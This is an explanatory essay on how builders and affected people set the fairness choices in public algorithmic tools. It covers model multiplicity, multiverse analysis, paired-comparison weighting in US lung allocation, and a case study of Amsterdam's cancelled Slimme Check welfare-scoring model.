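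On the other reading, multiplicity means that an individual's result may be arbitrary. Suppose two of the office's models each flag 150 applications and find 60 mistakes, but only 110 applications are on both lists. Whether the other 80 applicants (40 from each list) are flagged depends on which model the office happened to pick. If one of them is flagged and asks why, "your score was above the cut-off" is true but incomplete, because an equally good model would not have flagged them.

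The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman accept that such results can be arbitrary, but argue that this is a serious concern only when the same system is used so widely that it shuts a person out everywhere. A benefits applicant has nowhere else to apply, so their argument is a weaker defense for a public agency than for most companies.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Choosing the fairer model helps a group but doesn't make the result less arbitrary for the 80 individuals. The office could flag the 110 applications on which the models agree and have an official read the other 80 before deciding whether to check them. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) tested a similar idea in medicine, combining several models and withholding a prediction when they disagreed. This reduced arbitrary predictions and improved accuracy, presumably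 in part because the hardest cases were excluded. Somebody still has to decide the cases without a prediction, and reading 80 applications takes time.

### When AI agents make the choices

AI agents can now write a whole data pipeline, so a tool may include choices that no person considered. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested pipelines written by nine language models and found that they used sensitive attributes in 88.3% of cases. The lowest rate for any model was 71.2%. The study counts each such use as bias, which is too simple, since a builder may need the attribute for testing or fitting. But a public agency has to decide whether a score may use someone's sex or race, and the models usually included sensitive attributes by default.

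In the exploratory study *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026), pipelines built by agents predicted less well and were less fair than those designed by experts, and they varied a great deal. Instructing the agents to make the pipelines fairer did not reliably help. Both studies date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have appeared since, so the measured size of these shortcomings may already be out of date.

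The variation among AI agents may last longer, because it doesn't depend on agents making mistakes. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) describes AI analysts that reached different but defensible conclusions from the same data, depending on their underlying model and assigned persona. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that Bertran and colleagues found such analysts' results varied about as much as those of human teams. About a third of the 1,120 choices they recovered from the analysts' work were missing from their prepared list, and one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. An agency that tests only the choices it thought of may therefore miss an important one. To find more choices to test, it could have several agents build the same tool independently and then compare their code.

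Agents also make the testing less work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used them to run multiverse analyses of 324 finance papers. One agent set the list of alternatives before any agent saw their results, and no agent checked its own work. People would still have to judge which alternatives belong on the list. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) cautions that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide the effects that matter.

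### A procedure an agency can afford

Simson and colleagues describe four levels of effort. A team can list its choices and their alternatives, test one finished model in several ways, build models for a random sample of the combinations, or build models for all of them. At one minute per model, building all 61,440 would take about 43 days, while a 1% sample of 614 would take about ten hours.

The researchers drew such samples 50 times and compared the importance of each choice with the result from the full set. At 1%, the average correlation was 0.996, so the samples were reliable for identifying the few choices that mattered most. But the rankings correlated at only 0.529, so the order of the minor choices was unreliable. The number of models probably matters more than the percentage, and an office with 2,000 combinations probably wouldn't learn much from a 1% sample of 20.

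For the benefits office, a workable procedure would be:

1. List every choice, including software defaults, and note whether anyone considered an alternative. The table of 13 decisions by Kern and colleagues is a good template.
2. Cross out options that are unlawful or that nobody would defend in public.
3. Before building anything, fix the fairness measure, the groups, a minimum group size, and the smallest difference that would matter, such as 2 points or 10 people.
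4. Build all the combinations, or several hundred at random. For each one, record the mistakes found, the gap between groups and the list of people flagged.
5. Repeat this with several random splits into training and test data. Ignore any choice whose effect is no larger than the difference between splits.
6. Rank the remaining choices and pairs of choices by their effect.

Removing bad options can make it practical to run every remaining combination. If the office keeps four ways of filling blanks, two decisions on the debt feature, three treatments of age, three penalties, reweighting or none, and three cut-offs, it has 432 combinations. Running each on five splits of the data would take 36 hours at a minute per model. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) offers a free package called multiversum for such analyses. Once the choices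 are ranked by how much they change the results, the builder can settle those at the bottom and record the reasons. The few at the top should go to affected people, and Simson and colleagues have since based a public survey on this method.

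## Asking affected people to decide the settings

Ranking the choices by their effect gives the benefits office a short list to put to affected people. The organisers have to decide whom to ask, which step of the pipeline to ask about, and how much the answers will determine the result.

### Whom to ask, about what, and with what power

A random sample of 100 applicants would include only about nine who had gone through a needless check. The office should recruit more of them, along with people who gave up halfway through the form. The people who gave up have no completed application on file, so the office would have to find them through advice centres or tenants' groups.

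Early choices limit later ones, so it matters whether affected people take part in them. Applicants who help choose the label can decide that the tool should look for underpayments as well as overpayments. If the office asks them only after the model is built, they can only adjust how it looks for whatever the builder chose. Organisers more often ask people about their general needs than about the model itself. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review by Delgado and colleagues of 80 participatory AI projects, only 10% of which included stakeholders in choices such as which model or features to use.

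Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is still commonly used to describe how much power participants have. Arnstein wrote about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, in which officials often invited residents to meetings that changed nothing. The table applies the ladder's eight rungs to the five-year limit on old records.

| Rung | What the benefits office would do |
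|---|---|
| Manipulation | Put applicants on a board whose only job is to endorse the limit |
| Therapy | Hold sessions to cure applicants of their distrust |
| Informing | Send out a leaflet announcing the limit |
| Consultation | Survey applicants, then decide alone |
| Placation | Give applicants two of the twelve seats on the committee that decides |
| Partnership | Change the limit only if applicants' representatives agree |
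| Delegated power | Give applicants a majority on the committee |
| Citizen control | Let an applicants' organisation run the whole programme |

Arnstein called the first two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation nonparticipation and the next three tokenism, because officials can listen to people on any of these rungs and then do as they like. Amsterdam's standing council belongs among the middle rungs because it advised on the city's welfare check but did not make the decisions.

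Giving applicants more power over a decision isn't always better. Taxpayers also have a stake in wrong payments, officials are legally responsible for them, and a dozen applicants on a committee may not represent the thousands of others. The office could reasonably use partnership for the debt feature and consultation for the wording on the screen, but it should tell people which it is offering before they commit their time.

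### A survey on eight choices

Simson and colleagues tested whether members of the public can answer questions about a pipeline. They reused the task from their multiverse analysis, predicting public health coverage among Americans on low incomes, and described eight choices and their trade-offs in plain language. Respondents could also say that they didn't understand, decline to answer or suggest another option.

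| Choice | Options | Answer in the most popular combination |
|---|---|---|
| Racial groups in the training data | Any combination of nine | Keep all nine |
| Sensitive features to leave out | None, race, sex, both | None |
| Income | Exact, $10,000 bands, three or four equal-sized groups | Exact, just ahead of $10,000 bands |
| Type of model | Simple, more complex | More complex |
| Fairness measure | Sensitivity, precision | Sensitivity, though answers split almost evenly |
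| Groups to compare | Each separately, or the largest against the rest | Each separately |
| People to test on | Six options, such as the nearest big city | The whole population |
| Groups missing from the training data | Leave out of the test too, or include | Include |

The first four choices determine the model. There are 511 ways to keep at least one of nine groups, so there are 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. The other four choices determine only how to test a model. The team built every model and tested each in all 48 ways.

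About half of the participants chose the same combination of racial groups out of the 511. They divided almost equally on the fairness measure. About half chose sensitivity, wanting the tool to catch the same share of true cases in every group, and the rest chose precision, wanting the same share of flags to be right in every group. With a result this even, the agency has to choose the measure itself, give its reason, and report both measures.

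For each choice, fewer than 10% of participants said they didn't understand the description. Many more ticked nothing or said they preferred not to answer.

The team found that the most popular model was close to the Pareto frontier, the set of best available trade-offs between prediction quality and the fairness gap. This is encouraging, but it may not reflect good judgement. The model keeps every group, every feature and the exact income, so someone who simply dislikes throwing information away would choose it without understanding how it works.

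The second most popular answer about which groups to include was to use only White people's data. Following it would mean training a model on the majority and applying it to everyone. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text may have nudged people towards this answer. They included the option to see how the public would respond to a harmful practice that researchers often follow, but they advise against including such options in a real survey.

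Participants were also somewhat more likely to keep a group if they belonged to it, which is a good reason to recruit from every group a tool will score.

The participants were 517 unpaid volunteers who were not subject to a real tool and whose health coverage did not depend on their answers. Most were visitors to a music website who had come to play a game, guessing whether songs were made by AI, and found the survey attached to it. Of 1,403 recorded sessions, 375 reached the end. People in Western countries, especially the United States, were over-represented. Benefits applicants might answer more carefully because the result would affect them, or might refuse to answer because they distrust the benefits office.

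Simson and colleagues suggest using the answers mainly to rule options out, leaving the developers to choose among the rest. The benefits office's multiverse analysis had 432 combinations. If applicants reject filling blanks with "never worked", the four ways of filling blanks become three, and if they reject the debt feature, two options become one. That leaves 162 combinations, among which the developers can look for the most accurate and even-handed model. Rejecting options is easier for respondents than choosing the best setting, and it gives them a power they can verify by checking whether the rejected options are in the code.

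### Turning paired comparisons into weights

A survey of this kind works for settings with a few distinct options. Some tools instead add up several considerations, so the office needs a number for how much each one counts. Few people can say whether children should count for 20% or 30% of the total, but most can say which of two considerations matters more.

Suppose the office tries to phone flagged applicants before it starts a check, but can reach only 50 of the 150 in the first week. It wants to rank them by three facts: whether they have an eviction notice, whether they have children at home, and how long they have waited. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives a weight for each fact from comparisons of two facts at a time. A tutorial by Aragón, Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues explains the method for public health departments.

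One applicant says that an eviction notice is twice as important as having children and four times as important as a long wait, and that having children is four times as important as a long wait. To calculate each fact's weight, the office multiplies its three ratios (including 1 for its comparison with itself), takes the cube root, and divides by the sum of the three cube roots.

| | Compared with eviction notice | Compared with children | Compared with long wait | Cube root of the product | Weight |
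|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notice | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55% |
| Children | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 34% |
| Long wait | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 11% |

The applicant's answers are slightly inconsistent. They rated an eviction notice as twice as important as having children, and having children as four times as important as a long wait. Those answers imply that an eviction notice is eight times as important as a long wait, but the applicant said four. The method calculates a compromise of about five. A large inconsistency would suggest that the person was guessing or had misread a question.

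The applicant may not have noticed that these weights put everyone with an eviction notice ahead of everyone without one, even a family that has waited longer than anyone else. Someone with a notice gets at least 55 points, while someone without one can get at most 34 + 11 = 45. The office should show people the resulting list and let them change their answers.

The builder also has to decide how to convert each fact into points. If people get the full 11 points for waiting after ten weeks, each week is worth 1.1 points, but if they get them after four weeks, each is worth 2.75. A builder who consults people about the weights but sets these scales alone still makes a large part of the decision.

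Combining people's answers can hide a disagreement. If one applicant considers an eviction notice four times as important as having children and another considers it a quarter as important, the usual average (the square root of 4 × 1/4) is 1. The office would then treat the two facts as equally important, which neither applicant believes. The office should publish the spread of answers along with the average.

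### Who gets a donated lung

The United States used this method to help set the weights in its system for allocating donor lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national matching system, wanted a single score for each patient to replace rules that relied heavily on distance. Statistical models estimate how long a patient would survive with and without a transplant, but people decide how much weight to give those estimates relative to distance, age and other considerations.

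Between August and October 2020, the network asked anyone interested to compare six attributes in pairs. OPTN's account of later work on kidneys describes the method: a participant sees two attributes and decides which is more important if all else is equal. Its lung committee, made up mostly of transplant doctors, did the same exercise. Working backwards from the rankings that the existing rules produced gave a third set of weights. According to *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, those weights are useful mainly because they let people compare what a policy does with what they think it should do.

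| | Old rules | Committee, 2020 | Public, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of placing the organ, mainly distance | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Being a child | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Survival after transplant, as a share of survival and urgency together | 33% | 25% | At least 44% in every group | 50% | 50% |

Under the old rules, distance made up four fifths of the decision, a by-product that nobody had proposed. Both doctors and the public wanted it to count for about a tenth. They disagreed, though, about how to weigh survival against urgency. The committee gave urgency three times the weight of survival, while several groups of participants weighted the two about equally.

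The committee planned to discuss the differences and then repeat its own exercise. The network's staff asked members to argue for views they didn't share, and gave them software that showed how any set of weights would reorder real lists of patients. The final score gave survival and urgency equal weight, as those groups had. It also estimates survival over five years instead of one, after an attendee suggested that participants were probably thinking of the longer term. The public exercise therefore seems to have changed the result, although the committee might have made these choices for other reasons.

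The participants were not representative of the people affected. OPTN (2020) reports that nearly 200 people took part, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. Only 17% of the 57 patients, about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or had a relative who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. Staff of the organisations that recover organs gave more weight to easy placement than other participants did, so a different mix of participants would have produced different weights. When someone proposed another round, the network's staff replied that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample, which is a fair defence of the sample's size but doesn't address which groups were missing.

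People had another chance to object during two months of public comment before the board voted in December 2021, as OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) records. The new score came into use on 9 March 2023, according to *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*. Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, report that early analyses found higher transplant rates. Hartwig chairs the lung committee, so the paper is partly an assessment of the committee's own work.

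In 2025 the balance shifted back towards distance. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had found that hospitals and organ recovery organisations were bypassing the ranking more often since the score came in. The board asked the lung committee for changes that would reduce this. OPTN (2025) records that, at a committee meeting on 17 November, a member pointed out that such bypassing had recently declined and suggested waiting. An HRSA representative replied that the new framework existed to allow such adjustments.

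Three days later the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight for easy placement from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure. According to the OPTN minutes, the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score at that point and had little time for modelling. Its members still voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% with a revised distance scale would be the most responsible option if the board had to act.

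Raising one weight lowers all the others. The remaining attributes used to share 90 points and now share 85, so each shrinks by about 5.6%. That can change who comes first. Suppose a patient far from the donor has earned 40% of the points for the other attributes and 30% of those for placement, while a nearer patient has earned 35% and 70%. Leaving aside the revised distance scale, their totals are:

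| | 10% for placement | 15% for placement |
|---|---|---|
| Farther patient | 36 + 3 = 39 | 34 + 4.5 = 38.5 |
| Nearer patient | 31.5 + 7 = 38.5 | 29.75 + 10.5 = 40.25 |

In a February 2026 letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and seventeen other patient groups asked why the board had acted without public comment and against what they called the committee's unanimous opposition. They also argued that the committee's modelling showed more deaths among patients waiting for a lung. The minutes support a milder version of both complaints. The committee was reluctant but named the option that the board adopted. Its modelling linked rising deaths to weights above 15%, though short patients were sensitive to the change even at 15%.

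HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) announced that the new weights were in effect and that the public could comment until 3 July. In the comments published with OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Penn's lung transplant programme wrote that the evidence didn't justify the change. Several patients and relatives sent the same template letter with their own stories added. Under the board's resolution, the change expires after twelve months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The Lung Transplant Foundation says the change took effect in May, so it would expire in May 2027.

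In early 2022, the network also asked people to make paired comparisons for kidneys and pancreases, but it hasn't finished either score. Lynch (2025) explained in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets* that HRSA had paused the work mainly because money was short and patient safety took priority. HRSA wants a plan to reduce bypassing of the lung ranking before the work resumes.

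The public's 10% weight lasted three years before it was raised by half. An emergency power to change weights may well be necessary in a system that decides who lives, but people who took part in 2020 could reasonably have expected a say before the increase. A benefits office that asks applicants to set weights should therefore agree with them on who may change the weights later, for what reasons, and with how much notice.

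### Models that vote

In WeBuildAI, a project described in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked people about specific cases rather than abstract attributes. The project concerned 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that serve people in need. Each donation can go to only one place, and the nearest organisation may not be the one that needs it most.

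Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each built a model of their views. They could choose between pairs of possible recipients, described by facts such as travel time and local poverty, and let a learning algorithm infer how much weight they gave each fact. They could also set the weights directly. Participants then compared the two models and kept the one that represented their views better.

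When a donation arrived, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each place. With three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Suppose a donor's model ranks them A, B, C, a volunteer's ranks them C, B, A, and a staff member's ranks them B, A, C. A gets three points, B four and C two, so the food goes to B, which one model ranked first and the other two ranked second.

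Lee and colleagues report that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly than the staff had. Building the models also made the charity's staff aware of inconsistencies in their decisions. The project was small, and everyone in the community broadly wanted the same thing. Parents and child-protection workers would probably agree less, and a voting rule gives a prejudiced ranking the same weight as a considered one.

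The lung exercise asked people to compare attributes, which is quick and produces weights that are easy to publish, but people may not foresee what the weights will do. WeBuildAI asked people to compare cases, which gave them something concrete to react to, but the algorithm has to infer the reason for each choice. If an applicant always puts the family with an eviction notice first, and those families in the examples also have children, nobody can tell which fact mattered. The builder should vary the facts independently and show people the inferred weights.

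### Workshops and panels

Questionnaires suit choices that someone has already identified and can explain in a paragraph. Workshops take more time per person but let people ask questions, disagree and raise issues the organiser hadn't thought of. Most of the evidence on workshops in this field comes from child protection.

Anna Brown and colleagues, in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), held workshops with 83 people, including families who had been through the child-protection system, agency employees and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they distrusted the existing system. If parents expect the worst from whoever acts on the score, an agency will gain little by explaining its model better. Some of the research team had helped build the Allegheny tool, but the finding is unfavorable to the agencies that use such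 tools.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues asked about the settings more directly in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). They gave participants software for examining a model's data and predictions, and interviewed them as they used it. Someone who might have no opinion about "equal false positive rates" can look at two similar families with different scores and explain what seems wrong. The interviews produce reasons as well as preferences, and a builder needs those reasons to make choices the interviews didn't cover.

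The benefits office could hold a half-day workshop. The builder brings twenty old applications with the names removed and marks which ones the tool would flag under two settings, say with and without the debt feature. Participants read the files and discuss the ones that differ. After that, the builder shows them the monthly totals, in which the debt feature finds one more mistake and adds 16 checks on people who once asked for help with debt. Participants say which setting they would accept, and someone writes down why. Seeing the files first makes it harder to dismiss the 16 extra checks, and the totals then keep one moving story from deciding the choice.

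Simson and colleagues suggest combining the methods by having a small group discuss the choices in depth and identify the crucial ones before a larger survey. This would partly address the survey's main weakness, which is that the organiser writes the options. Participants need to be paid for their time, particularly if they are poor. A standing panel can learn enough to follow technical discussions, but its members may become less like the people they represent as they get used to the role, so their terms should be limited.

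The *Situate AI Guidebook*, which Anna Kawakami and colleagues published in 2024, is for an earlier stage, when an agency is deciding whether to pursue a proposal. They developed it with leaders, developers and frontline workers from four American public agencies and with three community advocacy groups. Its discussion questions fall under four headings: the goals and intended use of the tool, its social and legal implications, the limits of the data and model, and how the organisation will govern it. The questions on implications and on data and model limits could help an agency discover, before it has paid a vendor, that its label records officials' habits. The guidebook structures the discussion but gives nobody a vote, so an agency can answer every question and still do what it had planned.

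### Criticisms of participation

Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look legitimate. They point out that much participation is unpaid work, such as labelling images or correcting errors, and that consultation often takes people's knowledge without giving them lasting influence. A single workshop is especially open to this complaint, because the office would gain publicity and the applicants would gain little.

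The critics are right that involvement by itself proves nothing, which is a reason for the office to make binding commitments rather than leave the settings to the builder. Before the first meeting, the office can publish which settings are open to change and what results would lead it to change them. Afterwards, it can publish what participants wanted and what it did. If it can't point to any setting that participants changed or could have changed, it should call the exercise research and pay them accordingly.

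Voting can also override the people whom a tool burdens most, since they are often a minority of those affected. Suppose the office asks 200 applicants whether it may fill blank employment histories with "never worked". Of the 160 non-migrants, 16 object, and of the 40 migrants, 28 do. Overall, 78% accept the method, although 70% of the migrants, who would bear most of the harm, reject it. Simson and colleagues also warn that majority votes can reinforce existing power inequalities.

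The office could count each group's votes separately and drop any option that more than half of a group rejects. This protects the migrants here, but someone still has to define the groups, and in a very small group two or three people could block an option. It also doesn't help if the minority is too frightened to take part. Some protections, such as the legal ban on discrimination, shouldn't depend on a vote.

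People's answers may also be less stable than a table of weights suggests. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18% of the time on average. If 100 applicants vote 52 to 48 and each has a 15% chance of answering differently next week, the count could easily shift by three or four votes, which could reverse the result.

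That is a reason to treat close votes as ties and to ask important questions twice. It is a weaker reason not to ask at all, because officials' judgements vary too. Some changes of mind are improvements, as when people in the study by Nyarko and colleagues reconsidered after reading an explanation. The office should record the answers people give after the explanation, and publish the explanation so others can check whether it was slanted.

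The most basic objection to a questionnaire about settings is that it assumes there will be a tool. Samantha Robertson and Niloufar Salehi make a version of this argument in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020), using the example of software that assigns children to schools. Even a system that satisfies parents' preferences as far as possible can't give many of them the good nearby school they want. Asking parents to rank the available schools treats a shortage of good schools as a matter of individual taste.

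Logan Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups on child-welfare models partly to ask the wider question. These were the groups whose concerns Allegheny County dismissed. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) reports the results. Asked to imagine other uses of data and technology, participants proposed tools that would support families instead of scoring them, and changes that needed little or no technology. A survey on whether to include juvenile probation would have missed these proposals.

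If the legislature requires an agency to look for wrong payments and staff can't check everyone, the agency needs some way of choosing whom to check, but it doesn't have to be a model. The benefits office could include "no model" in its survey and explain what that would mean. If staff picked 150 applications at random, they would find about 15 mistakes a month instead of 60, and would check about 135 people with correct applications instead of 90. But nobody would face a check because of their debts, their language or a gap in their employment history. A third option could be to spend the builder's fee on a clearer form in more languages, so that fewer applications contained mistakes. Some applicants would still choose the model, and the office would then have a better claim to their consent than if it had only asked where to put the cut-off.

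## Amsterdam's welfare check from first design to cancellation

Amsterdam asked a council of benefit recipients and their representatives about Slimme Check (Smart Check), a tool for scoring welfare applications, and the council advised against using such a tool. The city went ahead, tried the tool on real applications in 2023, and cancelled it that November.

Outsiders know a great deal about the welfare check because the city released its code, documents and several versions of the model when journalists asked. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for groups such as women or parents. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes this arrangement and notes that the city couldn't recreate its original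 split between training and test records, and that some totals for the later model don't match the city's own bias report. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and their main findings agree with internal city reports, so the figures are probably sound but not exact.

### Aims, label and features

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports, based on the city's figures, that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The applicant may be waiting for money during the investigation. In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first selection. It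 wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and do better than caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection.

The builders trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled for whether the application was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Two employees could judge the same unexplained deposit differently, and the model would learn from both judgments. Since the label records staff judgments, even a perfect test result would only mean that the model's output matched those judgments.

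The builders chose an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds these up, so staff can see how much each fact raised or lowered a score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefit applications, the value of the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file. The builders left out sex, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnic origin. An official can see that having four addresses raised someone's score, but still has to find out whether that person was hiding something or sleeping on friends' sofas.

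The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee would then decide whether the application deserved an investigation. If so, a colleague would investigate, and someone in another department would make the final decision on the benefit.

### Which errors to equalise

The city wanted the model to perform equally well for different groups, so it had to choose a measure of performance. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first model.

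| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants were 29% worse off than Dutch ones when measured by the false positive share, and 70% worse off when measured by the false positive rate. Dutch applicants were worse off when measured by the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

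Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because an investigation without cause harms the person investigated, and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw it as a measure of how efficient the predictions were, which it considered less important than the overall effect on vulnerable groups. The choice is defensible, but the reason for rejecting the alternative is a little unfair, since applicants can also use the false discovery rate to judge how good the city's grounds were for suspecting people like them.

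The false positive share divides the number of wrongful flags in a group by everyone in that group, including people whose applications do deserve an investigation and who therefore can't be wrongly flagged. This matters in the test data, where the rates in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had the label "investigation-worthy". If the city had brought both groups' false positive shares to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have faced a 34% chance of a flag, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. In everyday use, few applications deserve an investigation, so each group's false positive share is close to the chance that someone with nothing to investigate is flagged. The city's measure therefore suited its real caseload better than its test data.

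### What a score of 0.56 meant

More than half of the training cases were positive, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so the scores need the base-rate correction. If the two rates are taken as 50% and 7%, the corrected odds at the cut-off are:

(0.56 / 0.44) × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096

Odds of 0.096 are a probability of about 9%, so this was roughly the chance that an application deserved an investigation if the applicant scored just above the cut-off. The chance was higher for applicants with higher scores.

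Under the cost formula, an office that flags people at a 9% risk treats a miss as about ten times as bad as a wrong flag. If it flagged them at a true 56% risk, it would treat a wrong flag as slightly worse than a miss. An official who read the score as a probability would therefore have thought the tool gave more weight to avoiding wrong flags, when it gave far more to avoiding misses. The city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94 to flag only applicants whose real risk was at least 56%.

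This calculation assumes that the scores were accurate for the training data, and that the training data differed from the caseload only in having more positive cases. Its weakest assumption is that 7% is the true share of applications that deserve an investigation, because caseworkers flagged some people needlessly and presumably missed others. If the true share was 3%, the chance at the cut-off falls to 4%, and if it was 14%, the chance rises to 17%, both far below 56%. Reweighting later changed the scores somewhat, so the result is only a rough guide to the model the city piloted.

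The same mismatch could explain why a model that looked efficient in tests would create more work. Judging by the table, the first model caught 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved an investigation and wrongly flagged 26% of those who didn't. If those rates held for 1,000 ordinary applicants, of whom 70 deserved an investigation, the model would flag about 31 people correctly and 240 wrongly. About 89% of its roughly 270 flags would be wrong, and caseworkers would flag only about 70 people in total. The real result was probably less extreme, because the model was trained on people whom someone had already found suspicious, and most ordinary applications look more innocent. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the cut-off was probably too low, and pointed out that the city could easily have raised it.

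### Reweighting, and the bias that reversed

City analysts first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

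Uneven selection of the training cases, as in Rotterdam, may explain this mirror image. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to investigators on weaker grounds, the training data would make foreigners and men look riskier. This is conjecture, but for nationality it fits the figures of 60% and 47%.

The builders responded by reweighting the training records by Western and non-Western nationality. In testing, this made the false positive shares of the two groups almost equal. Guo and colleagues report that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's internal tests.

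Other gaps grew after reweighting. The false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants moved further apart, presumably because non-Dutch applicants now needed a more suspicious record to reach the cut-off. The first model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disadvantage increased. A city spokesperson said that the city's bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. Better records can sometimes avoid them by adding information, which reweighting doesn't do.

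Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting bias on one characteristic could still leave a model unfair to people with certain combinations of characteristics. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and a model wrongly flags 15 migrant women, 5 migrant men, 5 Dutch women and 15 Dutch men. Migrants and Dutch people each have 20 wrong flags among 200 people, and so do women and men. Yet a migrant woman is three times as likely as a Dutch woman to face a needless investigation.

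In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality, but it doesn't readily explain the change for women, because the builders hadn't reweighted by sex. A different set of applicants, the low cut-off and chance could each have contributed.

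Chance is a more plausible explanation for the gap if the model was rarely wrong. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the numbers would be 160 and 195, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. At the lower error rate, the city would have needed some 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

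### Two accounts of the pilot

The sources disagree about when the pilot took place. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August 2023. *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account on the city's research platform, gives April to August. The register entry, evidently written before the results were in, gives April to July. Guo and colleagues report that officials had planned to start in March, so the pilot may have begun late.

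The sources also disagree on a more important question, whether the model did better than caseworkers. Goelzer writes that in the city's final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mainly led to more investigations, and that the applications it flagged were hardly more likely than before to warrant one. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes the model as no more effective than caseworkers, though it misdates the cancellation to autumn 2024.

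The two accounts can't both be true of the same count. If caseworkers flag 100 applications and 45 deserve it, 55 flags are wrong, while a model that flags 120 and is right equally often makes 66 wrong flags. Goelzer's account could still be correct if the evaluation counted only investigations left after an enforcement employee had dismissed the weak flags, or if it used a different period for comparison. Sources also disagree about the basis for comparison. Guo and colleagues write that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

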